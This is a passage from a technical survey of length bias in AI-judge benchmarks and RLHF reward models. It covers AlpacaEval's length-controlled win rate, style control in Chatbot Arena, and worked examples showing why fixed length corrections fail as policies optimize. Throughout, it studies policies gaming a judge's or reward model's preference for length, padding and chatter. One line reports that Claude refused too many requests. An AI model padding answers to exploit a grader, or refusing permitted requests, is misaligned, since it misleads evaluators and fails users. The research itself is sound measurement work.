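Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, in a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, and reuse them. They fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model, using that model's comparisons, so a new entry does not change older scores. If training makes a policy's answers longer, the next evaluation re-estimates the effect of length from the new answers, which a fixed length correction would not do. The form of the regression, the prompt difficulties, the baseline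 and the judge stay the same.

### From a raw to a controlled win rate

Suppose a model's answers are 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's on half of the prompts and equally long on the rest. The standard deviation of the length difference is then 500 characters, so the difference on the first half is two standard deviations. Suppose also that the fit gives a model term of −0.5 and $\phi=1$, and that the instruction term is 0.4 where the answers are longer and −0.4 elsewhere.

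| | Longer answers | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Instruction term | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length term | 0.96 | 0 |
| Predicted win rate | 70.3% | 28.9% |
| Prediction without the length term | 47.5% | 28.9% |

The raw win rate is the average of 70.3% and 28.9%, or 49.6%, which looks like a tie, but the length-controlled win rate is 38.2%. With only two kinds of prompt, many other coefficients would fit the same results. In practice, the 805 prompts cover many combinations of difficulty and length difference, which helps separate the effects of the regression's terms.

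### Validation

Dubois and colleagues compared the scores with users' ratings from Chatbot Arena. Over 38 models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is suggestive but not conclusive, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07. The correlation was already high without the control, probably because the leaderboard includes both very weak and very strong models. A high correlation over such a wide range is little evidence that the score can distinguish two policies trained from the same starting model, which is what most of the studies in the previous sections use it for. Arena voters may also favor longer answers, so agreement with them does not rule out a remaining length bias.

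The second test was how far the score moves when the same model receives a request to be brief or detailed.

| | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
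| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across a model's concise, standard and verbose versions fell from 25% to 10% of the model's average. In percentage points, however, most of the improvement is in the first two rows. Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points by switching from concise to verbose answers, compared with 15 before the correction, and the range for the two weakest models grew. The relative measure looks better partly because the correction roughly doubled the win rates of the last four models.

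*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a single Llama-3-8B model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the word limit in its prompts. Some of this variation may be justified, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful, but developers can still raise the score by adjusting length.

The correction also moved GPT-4's June 2023 version, which averaged 1,140 characters per answer compared with the baseline's 2,049, up 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO that averaged 2,616 characters fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias, although it is impossible to tell from the rankings alone whether anyone trained them to do so.

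### When answers never match the baseline's length

The regression can predict the win rate at equal lengths only if its data include enough answers close to the baseline's length. Statisticians call this condition positivity or overlap, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check it. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation.

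The regression cannot separate the length term from the model term when all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's. If every answer is longer by at least two standard deviations of the difference, the tanh is between 0.96 and 1 on every prompt, so the length term is nearly constant. With a raw win rate of 60% and an instruction term of zero, the two terms must add up to about 0.41, but many splits fit equally well. The controlled win rate would be 60% with $\phi=0$, 50% with $\phi=0.4$, and 36% with $\phi=1$.

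Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$, so the regression attributes as much as it can to the model term. In this example, the penalty pushes the estimate toward 60%, so the verbose model keeps most of its advantage even if that advantage is entirely due to length.

Dubois and colleagues introduced the penalty to prevent a different problem. Someone could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that are already about as long as the baseline's. The short answers would almost always lose and the others would often win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal lengths. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. Having some answers near the baseline's length is therefore not enough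 for a reliable correction if those answers were selected for their quality.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a lack of overlap may have affected one of their own results. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which made the model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its length-controlled win rate by 7 points. On the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, the best checkpoint improved by only 2.5 points and the average checkpoint by 0.5. They thought this mismatch was too large. It is less striking on the August version, where the best checkpoint gained 5 points. Length-controlled win rates and MixEval-Hard also measure different abilities.

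Another policy in the same study, trained on the same data with a different objective, is harder to explain. Its answers grew by about 10,000 characters, and its length-controlled win rate still rose by 1.9 points, even though its best checkpoint lost 6.5 points on the June version of MixEval-Hard. On the August version, the best checkpoint gained 1.7 points. But very long answers do not always get a favorable estimate. A third policy's answers grew by more than 12,000 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 22 points.

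Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) offer a cleaner comparison in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write answers within five length ranges and compared those answers with its standard ones, which average 364 words.

| Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
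| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Up to 708 words, the controlled rate changes far less than the raw one. Between the last two rows, the raw rate falls by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. The correction divides the model's odds of winning by about 2.1 at 708 words and by about 3.6 at 913. Since the same model wrote both sets and the same judge compared them, this sudden change suggests the estimate of $\phi$ is unstable when nearly all answers are far longer than the baseline's. The longest answers may also be somewhat worse, but that alone should have lowered both rates.

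D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking a model for shorter or longer answers when its answers and the baseline's don't overlap in length. This would provide comparisons at similar lengths, but only if the instruction changes the length without changing the quality in other ways. A simpler precaution is to report how often the model's answers are close to the baseline's length.

### Length and useful information

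Even with good overlap, equalizing length may remove credit that an answer deserves. Hu and colleagues argue that length matters to the judge mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide perceived quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure by the answer's conditional entropy.

Each experiment changed one component at a time. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than the originals. Asking for detailed answers without lowering desirability raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. The judge evidently does not reward every kind of length. Pasting an answer three times is easy to notice, though, so that experiment does not rule out a preference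 for subtler padding.

The regression has the same problem as applying a single length penalty to both the tap and Canberra questions. One coefficient, $\phi$, covers both useful steps and repetition, so setting the length term to zero removes credit for both.

Hu and colleagues asked 25 technology workers with expertise in language models to compare answers with the AlpacaEval baseline. The table shows the results for GPT-4 under three instructions.

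| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate in all three cases, and in six more with Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. Across all nine, the raw rate differed from the human rate by about 4 points on average, and the length-controlled rate by about 14. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable.

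That conclusion goes too far because the people voted on answers of different lengths, while the controlled rate estimates what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal. Even a perfect estimate would disagree with these votes if length influenced them, whether for good reasons or bad. The result does show that a length-controlled win rate poorly predicts which answers people would choose as written. Developers who want to predict those choices would do better to use the raw rate or, preferably, ask people.

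Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length from the start. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each prompt, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range. On these matched pairs, the judge's win rates for GPT-4 were within about one point of human win rates. Because people and the judge compared the same pairs, this shows that they agree when lengths are similar, but not that either measures quality correctly. Lengths can also differ considerably within a 200-word range. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a reference answer to a given length may change its quality.

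AdapAlpaca provides a useful check on whether training improves more than length. DPO lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, from 184 to 267 words. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 8.3 points, and its win rate against length-matched references rose by 7.0. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, but the references also differ in quality between length ranges, so the ratio of the two gains doesn't measure exactly how much length contributed.

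Another reply to the objection is to specify the length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many questions have no correct length without context, because a reader on a phone may want a few sentences and another reader several pages. Its version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to each prompt, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares any other answer with that shortest one. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time. The test rewards useful information that fits within the limit, which discourages padding. It does not measure how well a model chooses a length by itself, as most users rely on it to do.

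### Style control in Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

Human votes can be adjusted for style in a similar way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and markdown formatting to the analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, and the ranking changed. One motivation was the surprisingly high rank of the small model GPT-4o-mini. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes the model's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its distinctive lists and line breaks, but also to Claude refusing too many requests. A correction for length and formatting is not designed to remove the effect of refusals. Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge instead of voters, also offers style control. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena cautions that the analysis is observational, so a positive tone may go with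 better answers for reasons the regression does not capture. How far the Arena ranking tested style was still an open question in February 2026, when Liu (2026) studied it using logistic regression on 140,000 votes.

### Choosing checkpoints and training on the score

Researchers also use length-controlled win rates to decide which training method or checkpoint to keep. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) used AlpacaEval 2 to choose among variants of DPO and tune their settings, then reported the result on the same benchmark. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% for ordinary DPO to 51.7% for the best combination. The raw rate rose from 42.3% to 47.9% while answers became shorter, so a preference for length cannot explain the gain. With Llama-3-70B as a second judge, the length-controlled rate rose by 6 points but the raw rate by less than 2.

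Choosing the setting with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is, even if the scores are accurate on average. The length-controlled win rates in *RainbowPO* have a standard error of about 0.8 points. If 20 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Because all the settings share the same prompts, the errors are probably correlated and the effect smaller. Selection also favors policies that score too high because the regression misestimates their length term, such as the uniformly verbose model above. Rescoring the chosen setting on separate prompts would remove the bias from sampling error, but the regression could misestimate the length term again.

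Controlling for length also leaves the judge's other biases in place. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of AI judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A developer who selects for a higher length-controlled win rate may therefore select for some other stylistic trait the judge favors. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues relied mainly on MixEval-Hard, whose questions have known answers, partly for this reason and partly because AlpacaEval cost too much to run on every checkpoint.

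Using the score as a training signal requires a further change. Once the length term is gone, the regression's prediction depends only on the model and the prompt, so every answer by the same model to the same prompt gets the same value. It cannot tell the policy which answer to prefer. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their method could help in RLHF, and one way to adapt it would be to subtract the length term from the judge's verdict on each answer:

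$$r'(x,y) = \log\frac{f(x,y)}{1-f(x,y)} - \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{|y|-|y_b|}{s}\Big)$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that answer $y$ beats the baseline's answer $y_b$. Like the fitted curves for reward scores, this method corrects for length, and it needs values for $\phi$ and $s$. If developers estimate both from the starting policy and don't update them, the method becomes a fixed length correction, whereas the evaluation it came from refits $\phi$ for every model.

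The tanh would then create an incentive to write very long answers. As an answer grows from two to four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the penalty increases by only $0.035\phi$. If the judge's preference for length keeps growing over that range, the policy keeps almost all of the resulting gain. Evaluating the finished policy would re-estimate $\phi$, but by then too few of its answers might be close to the baseline's length for a reliable estimate.

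## Why a correction fitted to the starting lengths loses validity

A length correction can be exactly right for the answers that developers fit it to and wrong for the answers that the trained policy writes. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers estimate the correction on one distribution of answers.
2. Length reliance depends on that distribution as well as on the reward, so it can differ for other answers.
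3. Optimization changes the distribution.
4. The correction therefore need not remove the length bias from the answers that the policy ends up writing.

"Need not" is weaker than "will not". Some fixed corrections stay valid throughout training, because each of the first three steps has exceptions.

### Which answers the estimate comes from

The corrections from Huang and colleagues, ODIN and *One Bias After Another* all rely on answers collected before policy optimization, when the finished policy's answers do not yet exist.

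Developers who set a penalty by hand do not estimate $\lambda$, but they still need a way to judge whether a value is good enough. If they train a policy with each value and compare the results, they are using the policy-induced distribution, so the argument does not apply directly. The chosen value may still fail if they later lower $\beta$, train for longer or switch reward models.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates a new length coefficient for each trained model, but uses it only for evaluation. For each prompt, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of reward and length among the reference policy's answers, and uses them to normalize the trained model's rewards and lengths. It then fits a line relating reward to length across the trained model's answers to all the prompts and subtracts the length term, so the corrected reward has no linear correlation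 with length on those answers. If longer answers are better, the correction removes that advantage too, but the slope is measured on the same answers it corrects.

### One reward with several coefficients

Lamparth and colleagues define length reliance by least squares. Let $\phi$ be a list of features of a response, including its length, and let $\mu$ be a distribution of prompts and responses. The reliance of the reward $r$ on each feature is then the matching entry of

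$$g(r;\mu) = \big(\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\, r]$$

Both averages are taken over $\mu$. If the reward is an exact linear function of the features, the formula gives the same coefficients for every distribution on which no feature is a linear combination of the others. If the reward is a curved function of the features, the best linear fit depends on where the answers lie along the curve.

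On the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted, for example, a line through the answers below 100 tokens would be steep, while a line through the longest answers would be nearly flat. Neither slope would work for a policy whose answer lengths move from one range to the other.

A correction can increase the correlation it was meant to reduce. When *One Bias After Another* applied its verbosity correction to a reward model whose developers had already tried to remove length bias, the rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The correction changed the scores of short responses by less than 10% and those of long ones by up to 20%. One possible reason is that the model penalized verbosity in the answers used to fit the correction but favored longer responses elsewhere. In three similar reward models, the correlation did not change significantly. These correlations don't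 control for quality, so the increase doesn't prove that the bias grew.

Lamparth and colleagues calculate how much the choice of sample can matter in an example where the reward is a quadratic function of a spurious feature, such as length, plus linear terms for two other features. They keep the reward model, the reference policy and $\beta$ fixed and vary the sample used to fit the correction. If the sample's average length matches the reference policy's, the coefficient is 1.0, and subtracting the length term lowers the best policy's true reward by 0.10. If the sample's answers are shorter by 1.5 standard deviations on average, the coefficient is −1.4, so subtracting the length term adds reward for length. The true reward then rises by 0.14 because length correlates with quality in this reference policy.

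### How far training moves the answers

Training changes the distribution unless all the answers to a prompt have equal rewards, which would leave nothing to learn. In practice, the size and direction of the change matter.

This is hard to predict. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on four sets of preference pairs, all built from the same 32,000 prompts, with $\beta=0.1$ each time. The change in average length depended on where the pairs came from:

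| Source of the preference pairs | Change in characters |
|---|---|
| A judge's choice between other models' answers | −158 |
| A judge's choice between the model's own answers | +341 |
| A stronger model's answer preferred to the model's own | +597 |
| A stronger model's revision preferred to the original | +966 |

The figures are averages over the two best checkpoints of each run. Other training objectives widened the range of length changes, from 437 characters shorter to more than 12,000 longer. A developer who fits a correction before choosing the training data and objective cannot know which lengths the correction will have to cover.

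Training also changes what the answers contain. A policy may still average 200 tokens but have replaced explanations with lists or caveats, which may change the reward for an extra 50 tokens.

### A correction that passes its check and fails

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. Let $x$ be the length in standard deviations from that average, so that 250 tokens corresponds to $x=1$. (Here $x$ stands for length, because there is only one prompt.) Let $q$ be the true quality, scaled the same way. Both have normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so longer answers tend to be better. The reward model gives the score

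$$r = q + ax + \gamma x^2$$

An extra standard deviation of length adds about $a+2\gamma x$ points. As answers get longer, this bonus grows if $\gamma$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

Developers now regress the score on $q$ and $x$, using the reference policy's answers. Measuring $q$ is usually impossible, so this is a generous assumption. Because $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, $x^2$ is uncorrelated with both $x$ and $q$. The regression therefore gives a coefficient of 1 for quality and $a$ for length, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The developers subtract $ax$, which leaves

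$$r' = q+\gamma x^2$$

If they repeat the regression on the same answers, the length reliance is exactly zero.

To find the best policy, multiply the reference distribution by $\exp(r'/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(x,q) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2-xq+q^2}{1.5}+\frac{q+\gamma x^2}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent is still quadratic, so the new distribution is normal as long as it exists, and its mean is where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q=x/2+0.75/\beta$. Putting this into the derivative with respect to $x$ gives

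$$-x+\frac{0.5}{\beta}+\frac{2\gamma x}{\beta}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar x=\frac{0.5}{\beta-2\gamma}$$

The table converts this mean back to tokens.

| | γ = −0.25 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 206 | 206 | 207 |
| β = 1 | 217 | 225 | 250 |
| β = 0.6 | 223 | 242 | 450 |
| β = 0.5 | 225 | 250 | no optimum |

With $\gamma=0$, the corrected reward equals the true quality, so the middle column shows the right lengths. These exceed 200 tokens because better answers tend to be longer. The developers measured the same coefficient and subtracted the same term in all three columns. With $\gamma=0.25$, the correction is too weak and answers become too long, while with $\gamma=-0.25$, it is too strong and they stay too short.

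The failure appears when developers repeat the regression on the trained policy's answers, where the coefficient on length is $2\gamma\bar x$. Suppose the original coefficient $a$ was 0.5. With $\gamma=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, the new coefficient is also 0.5, so the corrected reward depends on length as much as the original reward did at the start. With $\beta=0.6$, the new coefficient is 2.5.

With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the correction still helps. The average length would be 300 tokens without it, and the right average is 225, so it removes 50 of the 75 excess tokens. With $\gamma=-0.25$, however, it lowers the average from 233 tokens to 217, which replaces an excess of about 8 tokens with a shortfall of the same size.

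With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the bonus $\gamma x^2/\beta$ grows as fast as the reference policy's probabilities fall, so the formula favors ever longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues give $2\gamma/\beta<1$ as the general condition for an optimum in such examples. Real systems cap answer length, so an optimum always exists, but when this condition fails, the cap largely determines how long the answers are.

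In this example, longer answers tend to be better, so the remaining length bias raises average quality. With $\beta=1$, average quality is 1.25 with $\gamma=0.25$ and 1 with $\gamma=0$. However, the policy with $\gamma=0.25$ has also moved about twice as far from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 1.03 instead of 0.5. If it had optimized $q$ alone and moved equally far, its average quality would have been 1.43, with answers of 236 tokens. The remaining length bias therefore makes the policy gain less quality than it could at the same KL divergence.

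### When a fixed correction stays valid

The argument fails when $\gamma=0$. The length coefficient is then $a$ for every distribution of answers, so subtracting $ax$ removes the bias at the start, at the end and at any $\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues show the same for linear rewards in general and conclude that only a nonlinear reward can make the measured reliance change with the distribution.

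A linear penalty works only if the bias has the same slope everywhere and developers estimate that slope correctly. If they can't measure $q$ and so regress the score on length alone, the coefficient is $a+0.5$ instead of $a$, because longer answers tend to be better. Subtracting the fitted penalty leaves $q-0.5x$. With $\beta=1$, the policy's answers then average 200 tokens, as they did before training, and average quality rises to 0.75 instead of the 1 it would reach with the correct slope. The unchanged average length is a sign of overcorrection here, though it may look like a success.

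Answers can get longer even with a perfect length correction. In the example, the average rises from 200 to 225 tokens because length is correlated with quality. Answers would also grow if length were instead correlated with something else that the reward model wrongly favors, such as elaborate formatting. The length correction would still be exact, but the extra length wouldn't reflect better quality. Average length alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

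### No answers at the new lengths

A developer who fitted a curve instead of a line would have noticed the $\gamma x^2$ term, at least over the range of lengths in the reference policy's answers. Outside that range, there is no data to fit the curve to. The length-controlled win rate has the same problem when none of a model's answers are close to the baseline's in length.

Suppose the answers in the calibration sample all have between 100 and 300 tokens, and two reward models both add 0.001 undeserved points per token in this range. Above 300 tokens, the first model stops adding points and the second adds 0.002 per token. Developers who see only the sample will choose $\lambda=0.001$ for both. A 400-token answer then scores 0.1 points too low under the first model and 0.1 too high under the second, relative to an equally good 300-token answer. With $\beta=0.04$, its odds against the shorter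 answer fall by a factor of 12 under the first model and rise by the same factor under the second. A flexible curve would do no better, since its shape above 300 tokens depends on how the fitting method extends it.

Above 200 tokens, Zhao and colleagues also could not distinguish the relation between length and score from noise in the data they used.

Before training, developers can in principle estimate the average length of the optimal policy's answers. If they know $\beta$ and the calibration sample consists of the reference policy's own answers, they can weight each answer by $\exp(r'/\beta)$, normalize the weights for each prompt, and compute the weighted average length. Lamparth and colleagues describe this method and warn that it becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favors answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

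This happens quickly in the worked example. With $\gamma=0$ and $\beta=1$, 10,000 weighted answers provide about as much information as 3,700 unweighted ones, which is plenty. With $\gamma=0.25$, the variance of the weights is infinite, so the few longest answers in the sample dominate the estimate. With $\beta=0.6$, the optimum averages 450 tokens, and the reference policy writes an answer that long only about three times in ten million. Reweighting therefore works best when the correction is already adequate.

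### Extra tokens that stop carrying information

In a sample of existing answers, length can predict quality because people who have more to say write more, but making an answer longer does not necessarily improve it. Fitting a correction is a prediction problem, while training is closer to an intervention because the policy changes its answers to raise the score.

Suppose a question has a useful short answer. Nine in ten of the longer answers add 100 tokens of helpful detail, which is worth 0.10 points and which the reward model scores correctly. The other one in ten adds 100 tokens of reassuring chatter, which is worth nothing but gets 0.15 points from the reward model. On average, the longer answers score only 0.015 points too high, so developers would set $\lambda=0.00015$ per token, which is close to no correction.

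The reward model prefers chatter to detail by 0.05 points. The table shows what the best policy does with the longer answers.

| | Share with chatter | Average excess score for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.015 |
| β = 0.04 | 28% | 0.042 |
| β = 0.01 | 94% | 0.141 |

With $\beta=0.01$, the average excess is more than nine times what the developers measured. A length penalty can't prevent this change, however large it is, because it subtracts the same amount for 100 tokens of detail as for 100 tokens of chatter. The change also doesn't require new lengths, since the longer answers have the same number of tokens throughout.

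If the reward model scored detail and chatter equally, the exact optimum would keep them in their original proportions. But if the policy kept writing longer answers, it would still eventually have to pad them, because a question has only so much useful detail.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a similar difference between prediction and improvement, though not for length specifically. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in two of their datasets, making small improvements to Llama's answers in the first and writing new ones from scratch in the second. The two answers in a pair shared about 43% of their distinct tokens in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The rewards for held-out pairs changed in much the same way during training on either dataset. But when the training objective raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones, the best checkpoint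 trained on the revised answers gained 7.65 points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, while the best one trained on the new answers lost 1.7.

They explain that training on pairs exploits any difference between the two answers, and that more of the differences in the second dataset were irrelevant to quality. If length is one of those differences, a regression on the pairs will measure how well length predicts the preferred answer, but not what happens when the policy writes longer answers.

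Lamparth and colleagues likewise argue that the regression coefficient subtracted in some corrections measures an association, and would equal the causal effect of length only under strong assumptions that preference data cannot confirm. Rewriting answers at a new length, as Kim and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring the causal effect, but only for the kinds of rewriting that developers think to try.

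### Correlations between prompts

A regression that pools answers to many prompts also picks up differences between prompts, which have no bearing on the best policy. These differences can even reverse the sign of the estimated slope. Suppose the calibration sample contains equally good answers to each of two questions:

| | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 tokens, score 1.0 | 200 tokens, score 1.1 |
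| Hard question | 300 tokens, score 0.4 | 400 tokens, score 0.5 |

For both questions, the reward model adds 0.001 points per token. But the hard question has longer answers and lower scores, so the pooled regression gives a slope of −0.0022. Subtracting this slope adds 0.22 points for every 100 tokens, so the longer answer to each question leads by 0.32 points instead of 0.1. With $\beta=0.04$, its odds rise by a factor of about 3,000 instead of 12, even though the pooled slope is now zero.

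Adding 0.8 to both scores for the hard question would change neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. But it would change the pooled slope to 0.001, which would make the correction exactly right. A pooled correction therefore depends on the average score the reward model gives to each prompt, which is arbitrary.

Lamparth and colleagues solve this by subtracting each prompt's average from both the reward and the features before running the regression. In the example, this gives 0.001 in either case. The method needs several answers of different lengths to each prompt, which many preference datasets lack. It also doesn't remove the other causes, because the within-prompt slope can still change when the policy's answers change.

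### A change in the scale of the reward

A length correction can also change the strength of optimization. If subtracting the length term changes the spread of the rewards and the training algorithm then rescales them, the rescaling acts like a change in $\beta$.

GRPO, for example, commonly divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. In the worked example with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the standard deviation on the reference policy's answers is 1.37 for the original reward and 1.06 for the corrected reward. Dividing by the smaller number makes the remaining reward differences larger. With a nominal $\beta$ of 0.6, the corrected reward would lead to an average of 278 tokens if training still divided by 1.37. Dividing by 1.06 raises the average to 383 tokens. The length term removed and the ranking of every pair of answers are the same in both cases.

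Removing the length term can also increase the spread of the rewards. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, length is negatively correlated with two other features that raise the reward. The length term partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the average squared reward from 1.25 to 2. Rescaling the reward would then weaken the optimization.

These figures use the scale at the start of training. Algorithms that re-estimate the standard deviation from the current policy's answers will keep changing the effective $\beta$, which may slow the growth in length if the scores become more spread out. Lamparth and colleagues propose giving the corrected reward the same overall scale as the original on the calibration distribution, to separate the effect of removing length from the effect of rescaling. They note that this does not control any rescaling during training.

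### Does the KL penalty keep the policy close enough?

With a large enough $\beta$, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward, and so the correction, is accurate. In the worked example with $\beta=4$, the average length is 206 or 207 tokens for all three values of $\gamma$, so the error in the correction hardly matters. But the policy also learns little. With $\gamma=0$, average quality rises by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 1 when $\beta=1$.

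At lower values of $\beta$, a large change in length can incur only a small KL penalty. If only the average length changes, by $m$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $m^2/2$. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, moving the average from 200 to 300 tokens gives a divergence of 2, and with $\beta=0.04$ the penalty is only 0.08 points. Training will still favor the longer answers if they gain more than 0.08 points on average. With this $\beta$, the average length in the WebGPT run of Singhal and colleagues still more than doubled.

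A $\beta$ that was safe in one run may also be unsafe in the next. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.6 adds 17 tokens if the correction is right, but 200 if $\gamma$ is 0.25. Developers can't use the coefficient they measured at the start to tell these cases apart, and they will often lower $\beta$ because the previous run seemed to be under control.

### Is a large penalty always safe?

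If the right coefficient is uncertain, developers might choose a penalty that is clearly too large and accept somewhat short answers. The drawback is easiest to see when the reward has no curvature. Suppose $\gamma=0$ and $\beta=1$, and developers subtract more than the true bias. The excess is measured in points per standard deviation of length (50 tokens).

| Excess penalty per 50 tokens | Average length | Average quality |
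|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 175 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 125 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | −0.5 |

With an excess of 2 points, the policy's answers are no better on average than before training, and with 3 points they are worse. The reward model now favors short answers, and the policy exploits this bias just as it would exploit a bias toward long ones. Quality falls in this example because the reference policy's short answers tend to be less complete.

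The correction can also harm qualities other than completeness. When Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with increasing length penalties, answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

A large linear penalty does not guarantee short answers either. If the bias grows with the square of the length, it eventually exceeds any penalty that grows in proportion to length. In the example with $\gamma=0.25$ and $\beta=0.5$, a larger $\lambda$ moves the point at which longer answers start to score higher, but no value of $\lambda$ creates an optimum. With $\beta=0.6$ an optimum exists, but an error of only 0.002 points per token in the penalty changes the average length by 50 tokens.

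## Corrections that are updated as the policy changes

If training makes a correction out of date, developers can update it during training. The methods for doing this re-estimate different things, and only one uses new judgments of quality.

| Method | What it re-estimates | New judgments of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative penalty | The average length of current answers to each prompt | No |
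| Length constraint | The penalty needed to reach a target length | No |
| Repeated regression | The slope of the reward against length | No |
| New preference labels | The reward model | Yes |

### Comparing each answer with its group

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³). GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt. GR³ computes their average length $\bar\ell$ and reduces each answer's reward according to its relative length:

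$$\hat r(x,y_i) = \frac{R(x,y_i)}{1+\alpha\,|y_i|/\bar\ell}$$

With $\alpha=0.33$, the value GR³ uses for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and an answer twice as long keeps 60%. An answer with zero reward gains nothing by being short, whereas a subtracted penalty favors short answers even when they are bad. In the paper's comparison, subtracted penalties of every size tested quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward.

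Rescaling only makes sense if zero reward has a fixed meaning, but the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. For chat, the researchers therefore used $R=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$, the predicted probability that an answer beats a reference answer to the same prompt.

The researchers choose $\alpha$ in a short phase at the start of training. They pick the largest value for which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost always, for example in 99.9% of cases, scores no lower than the group's mean after rescaling. They then keep $\alpha$ fixed, so only $\bar\ell$ changes with the policy.

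The chat runs trained Qwen3 models for 400 steps with eight answers per prompt, $\beta=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.00133$. Each cell lists the score and the average number of tokens.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1, 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9, 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1, 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2, 778 |
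| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5, 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8, 765 |

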